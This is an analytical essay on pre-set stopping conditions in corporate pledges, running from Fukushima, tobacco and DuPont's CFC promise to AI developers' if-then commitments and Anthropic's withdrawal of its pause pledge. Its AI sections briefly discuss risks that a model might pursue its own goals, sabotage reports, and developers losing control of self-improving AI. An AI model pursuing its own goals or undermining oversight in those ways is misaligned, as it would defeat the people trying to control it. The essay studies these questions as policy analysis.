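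The civil engineers were still considering the method on 11 March 2011, 33 months after Muto heard the estimate. That day a tsunami flooded most of the seaward part of the main building area to a depth of 4 to 5 metres. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* put the water level at 14 to 15 metres. The plant lost power and cooling, and three reactors melted down.

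By a rough calculation, the expected loss from a meltdown during the 33-month wait was about ¥67 billion. Japan's Association for the Study of Failure cites the government's 2002 estimate of a 20 per cent chance, within 30 years, of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake somewhere along the trench. At a constant yearly risk, that is about 2 per cent over 33 months. If only a quarter of such earthquakes would have flooded the plant badly enough to cause a meltdown, the chance of a meltdown was 0.5 per cent. A court later put TEPCO's losses at about ¥13.3 trillion, and 0.5 per cent of that is roughly ¥67 billion. A measure that halved the risk would therefore have been worth about ¥33 billion over those 33 months. Nobody in 2008 knew how large the losses would be, and TEPCO disputed the earthquake estimate. But even if the true risk was a tenth as large, inexpensive precautions such as watertight doors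 deserved serious study.

### How the courts divided

TEPCO shareholders sued former executives on the company's behalf, arguing that precautions such as emergency power on higher ground could have prevented the disaster. The executives replied that the risk was unpredictable and that the studies behind the estimate were not credible.

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the executives to pay the ¥13.3 trillion. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the court found the 2002 assessment scientifically reliable enough to oblige managers to act. The judges faulted the executives for leaving the plant unprotected during the review, when they could have waterproofed the main buildings and the rooms that held vital equipment. They did not fault Muto merely for consulting the civil engineers.

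The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment in June 2025. Presiding judge Toshikazu Kino accepted that TEPCO should have respected the 2002 assessment. But the court held that the long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The Taipei Times (2025) quotes the court's finding that the executives "cannot be found to have had this foreseeability" before the earthquake. On that reasoning, they could wait for the engineers without breaching their duty. The plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

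The criminal courts had also sided with the executives. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three of them of professional negligence, doubting that the 2002 assessment was "objectively reliable". The High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. The third defendant, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died. CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, objects in its *News Watch* that the trial court did not examine why the executives had delayed measures that employees requested. An acquittal means only that the prosecution failed to prove a crime, so it doesn't show that the wait was prudent.

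Much of the disagreement concerned which precaution the executives would have had to order. *Court Denies Responsibility of TEPCO Managers* (2025) describes the High Court's view that only shutting the plant down could have prevented the accident. A shutdown is very expensive, so a court that sees no alternative will demand strong evidence before requiring one. The 2022 judges thought waterproofing would have worked, and a company can justify it on much weaker evidence.

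Nobody can now test whether waterproofing would have kept enough equipment running. The earthquake was also much larger than the one TEPCO had modelled, which helps the executives' argument that they could not have foreseen it. But the 2022 court's distinction between ordering a review and leaving people unprotected during it is more useful for judging a promise to study a hazard, even though the court's judgment was overturned. An outsider can ask what executives did to reduce the risk without deciding whether they owe damages.

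Ethyl stopped exposing new customers by suspending sales of leaded petrol, but it resumed them after a study that could not detect long-term harm. TEPCO asked a suitable engineering body a legitimate technical question but left the plant exposed while it waited for an answer. A deadline with a default outcome could have helped in both cases. Health officials could have made permission to sell leaded petrol expire after five years unless independent researchers had completed the follow-up studies. TEPCO could have set a date in 2009 for waterproofing the plant against the 15.7-metre wave unless the engineers had by then given it a sound reason to use a lower figure.

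## Stopping conditions set in advance

A stopping condition is a finding, fixed in advance, that requires the firm to halt the hazardous activity. A deadline can force a firm to make a decision, but unlike a stopping condition, it doesn't settle which findings should count against the product.

A complete stopping condition has six parts. Calder, the invented solvent maker, promised to withdraw its degreaser if a study confirmed liver damage. The action in that promise was clear, but the trigger was vague and most of the other parts were unspecified.

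| Part | What it settles | A term Calder could have used |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which finding counts | Liver damage is at least twice as common in exposed workers as in others |
| Measurement | How researchers look for it | Yearly blood tests of all 3,000 workers and of 3,000 unexposed people |
| Judge | Who decides whether the finding has occurred | Three toxicologists whom the labour ministry appoints |
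| Deadline | When the judge must rule and the firm must act | A ruling by 1 March each year, and action within 30 days |
| Action | What the firm must do | End all sales and recall existing stock |
| Restart | What would let the firm resume | A ruling, after two more years of tests, that something else caused the damage |

One weak part can be enough to let a firm avoid stopping. Even the strictest trigger has no effect if nobody takes the measurement, and a firm that judges its own case can always find that the evidence falls short. Without a restart term, a firm can resume whenever it likes, and managers who fear a permanent halt have more reason to deny that the evidence requires stopping.

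### Why the terms should come before the results

Researchers who test new drugs have used stopping rules for decades. Before they enrol the first patient, they write down when a monitoring committee will look at the results, which outcomes it will compare and how large a difference should end the trial. They do this partly because repeated checks make a false positive more likely. If a drug does nothing and researchers check the data five times, each time accepting a result that chance would produce once in 20 trials, they have about a 14 per cent chance of seeing an apparent effect at least once. A sponsor who could stop at any time might stop then. Trial rules therefore require stronger evidence at the early checks. Many also require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

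Monitoring committees usually treat stopping rules as strong guidance, because no protocol covers every situation. But a committee that continues a trial after a stopping condition is met needs a reason, and anyone who reads the protocol can later see what the condition was.

A pledge to act on "proof" or "reputable evidence" has no such line. Suppose Calder's managers put the chance that the solvent damages livers at 10 per cent. Every two years a new study triples the odds that it does, so the probability rises to 25 per cent, then 50, 75, 90, 96, 98.8 and 99.6. If the managers had 90 per cent in mind when they promised to act on proof, they would stop after eight years. If they have since come to feel that proof means 99 per cent, they will stop after 14, and 3,000 workers will breathe the solvent for another six years.

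This can happen even if the managers are honest. When they signed, a halt was a remote possibility and 90 per cent certainty sounded like proof. Eight years later a halt means closing a factory, and the remaining 10 per cent of doubt looks much more important. If the pledge had stated a number, they would still be tempted to ask for more certainty, but they would have to change the pledge openly to do so.

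### Philip Morris's promise to stop "tomorrow"

In two speeches in 1954, the year of the Frank Statement, Philip Morris vice-president George Weissman promised that if the company had "any thought or knowledge" that it was selling a product harmful to consumers, "we would stop business tomorrow". He may well have meant it, since many tobacco officials at that time expected the claims about lung cancer to prove false, according to a lawyer who represented the industry.

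The promise had an extreme trigger, action and deadline, since a mere thought would close the whole company within a day. But Weissman didn't specify a measurement or say who would judge whether the trigger had occurred. The trigger was a belief inside Philip Morris, so nobody outside the company could show that it had occurred. He also said nothing about a restart, but that omission mattered little.

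By 1957 Weissman was telling tobacco growers that there was "not one shred of conclusive evidence" linking cigarettes with lung cancer. In three years he had raised his standard for stopping from any thought of harm to conclusive evidence of it, and he never had to withdraw the original promise.

Another vice-president, James Bowling, repeated the pledge to the *Wall Street Journal* in 1972, saying "if our product is harmful, we'll stop making it." The Surgeon General's advisory committee had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. If Weissman had named the Surgeon General as the judge, Philip Morris would have had to stop that year or openly break its word. In October 1999 the company acknowledged on its website an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes disease. Four months later, in a letter sent on its behalf to the US Securities and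 Exchange Commission, it denied that this amounted to admitting that cigarettes cause illness, and it went on selling them.

The size of the promised action should also have made listeners suspicious. Closing the company would have meant the owners losing their business, and nobody could force them to do it. A smaller promise, such as withdrawing one brand or ending advertising if a named body reached a specified finding, would have been much easier to believe.

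### DuPont's promise on CFCs

DuPont's promise is harder to judge, because the company eventually stopped making CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its vice-president Raymond L. McCarthy told Congress that year that the idea was "purely speculative" (Multinational Monitor, 1990).

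On 30 June 1975 DuPont set out its promise in a *New York Times* advertisement. "Should reputable evidence show that some fluorocarbons cause a health hazard" by depleting the ozone layer, DuPont was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". This wording comes from Greenpeace's transcription in *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company's conduct. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) quotes another version from that October, in which DuPont would stop "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

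This was a better trigger than Weissman's because DuPont named the chemicals, the mechanism and the kind of harm. But DuPont did not say whose evidence was reputable or how much ozone loss would count, and it set no deadline. "Prepared to stop" is also weaker than "will stop". DuPont probably expected never to have to act on the promise. Greenpeace cites a trade magazine that quoted DuPont's chairman about two weeks later calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale".

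While the research went on, DuPont lobbied to delay regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe report that it joined other companies in putting $3–5 million into university studies, and tried to persuade Congress and regulators that they could safely wait two or three years. It also warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Regulators and consumers ended most American use of CFCs in spray cans anyway. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to regulate other uses, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade group, to oppose the plan.

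Over these years, DuPont and its trade association described the missing evidence in different ways:

| Year | What the evidence had to show, or failed to show |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Some CFCs cause a health hazard through ozone loss |
| 1979 | Nobody had ever detected ozone depletion |
| 1981 | Either a well-established theory or a significant measured fall in ozone |
| 1988 | Nobody could measure how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change |

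The 1988 objection was not entirely new, since DuPont had used the word "cause" in 1975. But anyone who waits to measure the damage from a long-lived gas will act late. The journalist Eugene Linden points out that billions of pounds of CFCs already produced would keep rising into the stratosphere after production stopped.

DuPont had one good argument for waiting, which was that the forecasts kept changing. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981) noted that the predicted long-run loss of ozone had fallen from 16.5 per cent in 1979 to between 5 and 7 per cent. By 1983 the National Academy of Sciences had lowered the forecast to between 2 and 4 per cent.

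If DuPont had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs whenever the best forecast of ozone loss exceeded 5 per cent, and to restart once it fell below that, it would have had to stop by 1979 at the latest. It could then have resumed by 1983, two years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. So a precise condition can also lead to the wrong decision, in this case by allowing a restart based on a forecast alone. Still, for several years the halt would have given customers a reason to look for substitutes.

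### Twenty days in March 1988

In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. That month, an American research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole. Its instruments recorded chlorine monoxide, a product of the ozone-destroying reaction, at about 500 times normal levels while ozone fell sharply, according to the trade magazine C&EN (1988).

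Three US senators then wrote to remind DuPont of its 1975 promise. Richard Heckert, the company's chairman and chief executive, replied on 4 March 1988. He wrote that DuPont stood by its commitment, but that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the text Greenpeace reproduces. The Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol ten days later.

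In mid-March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group, reported its reanalysis of nearly all the available measurements. Average ozone over a broad band of the Northern Hemisphere, including most of the United States and Europe, had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent between 1969 and 1986. Winter losses reached 6.2 per cent. The panel blamed chlorine from human activity for most of the Antarctic loss, but said only that CFCs and other gases might explain the northern loss "wholly, or in part".

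On 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's letter, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988) reported that the company gave no end date but hoped to have substitutes for refrigeration within five years. DuPont officials said the senators' letter had not affected the decision. When they visited several senators to explain the new policy, they did not visit Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

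### Did DuPont keep its promise?

DuPont's defenders can point out that the company went well beyond the law, which required only a 50 per cent cut, and took a commercial risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that a promising replacement for a CFC solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* put DuPont's 1987 profits from CFCs at 50 per cent above the previous year's. A company executive later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision.

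The industry's 1981 paper offers stronger support. It argued that regulators could wait for a significant measured decline in ozone, and put the smallest detectable trend at 1 to 2 per cent per decade. The initials at its end, "RLMcC", suggest that DuPont's McCarthy wrote it. The northern losses the panel reported work out at about 1.0 to 1.8 per cent per decade. By the paper's standard, DuPont acted almost as soon as anyone could have detected the decline. It also acted before scientists had settled how much of the northern loss CFCs had caused, the gap Heckert had complained about.

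Maxwell and Briscoe think economic interest mattered much more than DuPont admitted. The end of CFC spray cans in America had left producers with too much capacity and poor margins. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, and few firms could make them, but customers would not pay that much while CFCs remained available. Regulation could therefore turn a marginal business into a lucrative one. On this account, DuPont made the real decision in 1986, when it backed worldwide limits, and the 1988 announcement only sped things up.

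DuPont's own explanation of why substitutes were not ready weakens the defense of its conduct. In its September 1986 position statement, DuPont said it had identified several workable alternatives by 1980 and could introduce them in about five years if the market or regulators provided the incentive. Yet it had spent the early 1980s resisting the regulation that would have provided that incentive, and it had stopped funding its research on alternatives.

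In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a systematic review of the science. They concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. Steed and the Alliance's director also expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. Management responded by supporting a cap on production. That was defensible if a cap would prevent the harm, but it was not what DuPont had promised.

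DuPont also resisted fast deadlines after 1988. The Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group's database, quotes DuPont's January 1990 testimony that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". In October 1991 the company adopted 1996 as its target, after new evidence that ozone was disappearing faster than expected (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

The speed of the announcement cannot settle the argument. A company that was following the science would have acted just after the panel reported, but so would a company that was watching the regulators, because the report made tighter rules almost certain. Three other kinds of evidence would help more:

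- **Internal standards.** A DuPont memo from before 1988 that named the finding on which it would stop would strongly support the company if the panel's results matched it.
- **Profit forecasts.** Board papers showing that DuPont expected to lose money by leaving CFCs would do the same. Papers showing that it was waiting for substitutes to become profitable would support Maxwell and Briscoe.
- **Other producers.** If firms with no substitutes to sell had also volunteered to stop after the panel's report, the science would look decisive. If only firms with good substitutes did so, the money would.

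The evidence now public suggests that DuPont took the science seriously but was willing to act on it only once it could foresee a future without CFCs. The panel's report best explains why the company acted in March 1988, and the prospect of selling substitutes best explains why it was able to.

The 1975 promise may have done little to delay regulation, since the restrictions on spray cans came anyway. It still had some value, because the senators could hold DuPont to it. But nearly 13 years passed between the advertisement and the phase-out, and DuPont could claim throughout that it was keeping its word.

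### If-then commitments for AI

In late 2023, AI developers began to publish conditional commitments about models they had not yet built. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes the general case for them. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and credits the name to another paper. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties are relevant because he argues for rules that let developers continue until a danger appears.

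In its basic form, a stopping condition requires the developer to have specific protections in place if a model has a dangerous capability, and to delay release or development if they aren't ready. Work can resume once the protections exist, so the commitment also includes a condition for restarting.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 per cent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model crosses the tripwire may release it only in a form from which a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model so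 securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

Measuring this capability is difficult because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. Researchers could have novices attempt similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but such experiments are slow and expensive. Most developers in 2024 used question-and-answer tests that were easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance, but passing doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, which would require the developer to act when tests show that a model is close to the tripwire. With a similar buffer, DuPont would have had to act on a credible forecast of ozone loss without waiting for instruments to detect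 it.

He counts it as an advantage that people who disagree about AI can accept the same commitment. Those who think dangerous capabilities are near expect protections soon, while those who doubt the danger expect to do little beyond testing. But this also makes signing weak evidence of good faith, because the commitment becomes burdensome only when a model approaches the tripwire.

The early policies varied in how much they fixed in advance. OpenAI's barred release above one level of risk and further development above a higher one. Anthropic's included a promise to pause, which the company later withdrew. Google DeepMind's listed dangerous capabilities and possible protections but let the company decide case by case which protections each capability required. An outsider could therefore have shown that a Google DeepMind model had crossed a threshold, but not that the company had to respond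 in any particular way.

Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to be enough. He thinks they are useful for learning which tests and protections work, but will need qualified outside auditors and the backing of law in the long run. He also thinks they suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, where a tripwire is harder to choose in advance.

He would also allow early commitments to include an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a competitor that doesn't follow the same rules is close to building a more capable model. "Close" needs to be defined as carefully as "reputable evidence." If the developer alone decides whether a competitor is close, it can release itself from the commitment as soon as complying becomes a burden.

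## Withdrawn pause commitments and the argument that no firm can stop alone

Anthropic was the first AI developer to publish a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, and it withdrew that promise in February 2026. It argued that a company that stops alone while its competitors continue may leave the world less safe. Any firm in a competitive industry can make the same argument, so outsiders need to know when it is a good reason to change a pledge and when it is an excuse.

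### From an emergency exception to a competitor clause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and matched each level to dangerous capabilities a model might have. If a model reached the next level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

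The policy always had an escape clause, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. From October 2024 the company could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

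The second clause is far easier to invoke. If Anthropic had five close competitors, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of matching its safeguards, all five would match them only 17 per cent of the time, and Anthropic could invoke the clause the other 83 per cent. The clause was in a footnote, although the promise was at the front of the document.

Between those two versions, in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments made no exception based on what competitors did, but each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them.

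Three companies' frameworks included exceptions that depended on what other developers did. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Meta's exception was less obvious. In 2025 it promised to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe and whose risk it could not reduce. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model, Meta's model is no longer unique in enabling the catastrophe, so the promise no longer applies.

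### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. The table compares the main terms of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) with the ones they replaced.

| Subject | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the escape clause applied | No general promise to pause |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
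| Stronger protections for more capable models | Promised by Anthropic, though largely undefined | Recommended to the whole industry |
| A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks | Threshold removed |
| Public reporting | Mostly about individual models | A Risk Report on overall danger every three to six months |
| Plans for better safeguards | No detailed public list | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |

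Anthropic kept some protections, including filters that block dangerous content and controls against theft of its models. It moved others to the recommendations, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

Anthropic also added outside review of its Risk Reports, but required it only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that matters to the overall risk. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

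Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps two conditional promises to delay, both in an appendix. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong safety case. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic can't yet match them. Anthropic itself decides whether these conditions are met. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation that most worries people who want a stopping condition.

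None of the later versions restored the general promise. In April Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it thought fit, a freedom it already had. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to require outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

The July update narrowed the research threshold. Anthropic now counts it as crossed if its models could replace all of its researchers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind models by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. The company added that steady progress would not count, even if it estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without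 AI. It also now guarantees the fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

### What the AI Safety Index found

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported in its AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

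Seven researchers and governance specialists graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence gathered up to 3 June, most of it public, and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer graded only areas within their expertise and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the seven shared the view about goalposts.

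Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has also long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so it tests policy views as much as conduct. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly.

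These objections apply more to the grades than to the finding about pauses, which anyone can check for Anthropic by comparing the old and new texts. The grades were not especially harsh on Anthropic. Its overall mark was C+, as in the previous edition, and its safety framework earned a B−, the best of the nine.

### The argument, premise by premise

Anthropic's case for the change has four steps:

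1. The total risk from AI depends on all frontier developers.
2. If one developer paused alone, the total risk would not fall and might rise, because the least careful developers would set the pace.
3. The developer that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.
4. So a developer should not bind itself to pause whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic conceded in the same document that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was changing the promise because it expected a conflict between keeping its word and reducing the risk.

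Few people dispute the first step of this argument. If five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident that year is 9.6 per cent.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. If one of the five companies pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance of an accident falls to 7.8 per cent. The pause fails to reduce the risk only if it makes the others more dangerous, for instance because they rush to take the paused company's customers. The risk from each of the other four would have to rise from 2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent to cancel the benefit. That could happen, but Anthropic would need to give a reason to expect it.

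The argument that no firm can stop alone is stronger for misuse than for accidents. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, so a pause by the most careful developer would hardly slow them down. But a company that pauses does remove its own share of the risk that a developer loses control of its AI. Automated AI research, the subject of Anthropic's most demanding threshold, raises the risk of losing control at least as much as the risk of misuse.

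Some evidence now bears on the third step. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend a successor, Fable 5, within days of its release. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company evidently kept its influence through both interruptions.

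Those pauses only interrupted releases, though, so Anthropic could keep developing its next model. A pause in development would set it back further. If Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as they used to, a six-month pause would give up as much progress as the company once made in a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus, puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and says it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. A pause of several years would ruin a company with those obligations. But he also puts its cash at $131 billion, which would pay for a great deal of safety research on its existing models. The third step is therefore plausible for a pause of years but weak for one of a few months.

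The argument also relies on Anthropic's own judgment that it is more careful than the companies that would replace it. Otherwise, losing its influence would not be bad for safety. That judgment may well be right, and the index's reviewers ranked Anthropic first. But other developers can believe the same of themselves, and if they all act on that belief, nobody pauses. The Future of Life Institute found that leading developers' recent calls for a pause all depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on identical, verifiable terms. No company had offered to go first, or defined what would start a pause, what would end it, and who would decide.

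### Whether a pause could prompt regulation

A pause by Anthropic might change its competitors' behaviour and government policy, both of which the company treats as fixed. Williams and Freund think people would have taken a pause as a credible sign that Anthropic considered the risk serious, and that this could have spurred action on the wider problem. They doubt that admitting to an unacceptable risk in a Risk Report would have the same effect if the company went ahead anyway.

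Whether a company should pause alone depends on how likely the pause is to lead to binding rules for everyone. Suppose the total risk is 10 per cent without a pause. A pause that prompts no regulation raises it to 11 per cent, because a careful company has fallen behind, and a pause that leads to binding rules cuts it to 5 per cent. The pause is then worth trying if its chance of producing such rules is more than one in six. Nobody knows the real chance, since no frontier developer has tried a long pause, and a government keen to win an AI race might let the other companies carry on.

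In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that government action on AI safety had moved slowly and that policymakers had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Four months later the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. So the government could act within days when a model's abilities alarmed it. That weakens the claim that the government would have ignored a pause, but it also suggests that a frightening model can get a government's attention without anyone pausing.

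### Whether Anthropic should have seen the race coming

The change is harder to excuse because Anthropic had anticipated competition. In its February announcement, Anthropic said it had known when writing the original policy that some of the later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

By Ayres and Klass's standard, a firm with special reason to expect that a promise will become too burdensome should disclose that it may back out if that happens. Anthropic had such a reason, and its footnote disclosed the condition. But many readers took the pause commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund say that the company failed to correct them. Some of those readers may have relied on the commitment when choosing an employer or arguing against regulation.

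This reply shows that Anthropic promised too much in 2023, but not that it should keep the promise in 2026. If pausing alone would make a catastrophe more likely, the people Anthropic made the promise to would want to release the company from it, although they could still ask for an apology and trust its next promise less.

Anthropic also had a reason for the change that was unrelated to competitors. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, so its staff had an incentive not to declare it. Any stopping condition that a firm judges for itself has this fault. This is an argument for an outside judge, but Anthropic removed the penalty instead.

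### Defenders and critics

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They grew more positive as they studied it. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause by arguing, truthfully or not, that it added little to the risk. Williams and Freund preferred that it drop the commitment and explain why. They valued the Risk Reports because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They had never thought a pause was likely, so they felt they were losing less than other critics did.

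They still criticise Anthropic for setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact. They say it could easily have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of the most capable models. They also worry that other developers will drop their pause commitments and add nothing in return.

Anthropic could also have promised a pause of fixed length, say 60 days, and let an outside body decide when the competitor clause applied. This would have limited what the company lost by stopping alone while keeping most of a pause's value as a warning to governments.

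The harshest criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the danger, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers had in mind the February change to the pause commitments and lobbying against safety bills.

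More than a thousand people signed the statement within a week, including Nobel laureates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Agreement across such a range is impressive, but some of the signatories run AI companies. The statement and the index are also not independent verdicts, because the chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute both signed, as did David Krueger, one of the index's seven reviewers.

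In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) replies that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He thinks a developer's choices about safeguards, testing and holding models back matter enormously in a world where many companies can build powerful systems. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a legal speed limit on self-improving AI among his proposals. This fits the collective-action argument, because a law would bind everyone at once. A critic can accept all of this and still object that Anthropic asks others to rely on its choices after withdrawing its most important promise about them.

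### Honest revision and bad faith

Firms sometimes have to change a pledge, and forbidding all changes would mostly lead them to promise less. Four features of a change help distinguish an honest revision from a bad-faith retreat.

| | Honest revision | Retreat in bad faith |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The firm announces the change and names what it is dropping | The firm edits the text and hopes nobody compares |
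| Reasons | Something the firm has learned since it made the pledge | Something it knew at the time |
| Timing | Well before the pledge would bite | Just before, or just after |
| Replacement | A new term that does some of the old one's work | Nothing, or a vaguer promise |

Anthropic gave fairly good notice of the change. It published the new policy with its reasons, listed earlier versions on its website and kept a log of changes, so "quietly" is a poor description of how it acted. But the February announcement never used the word "pause". In it, the company said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Karnofsky called the move away from pausing the biggest change of all, but he did so in a separate post.

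Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its pause commitment are mixed. It already knew about competition in 2023, but it had since learned that its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A company could not easily have known this in 2023. This is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but a weaker reason to remove the duty to stop when a threshold is clearly crossed.

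The timing of Anthropic's changes to its commitments counts against it. On 10 February 2026 the company said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. In May 2025 it had already removed some insiders from the list of thieves that its next level of security had to stop, in the same month that it first put that level into force. It argued that theft by the few employees capable of it made little difference to the risks in question.

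The February episode can be read more charitably. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had addressed the risk that the model might pursue its own goals. Anthropic had already promised sabotage reports for its most capable models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day. A firm trying to avoid the requirement probably wouldn't have done most of the work voluntarily.

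*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research. The filing came eight and a half months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The nearest equivalent in the old policy was the highest research threshold, and reaching it without the required safeguards would have meant pausing or invoking the escape clause.

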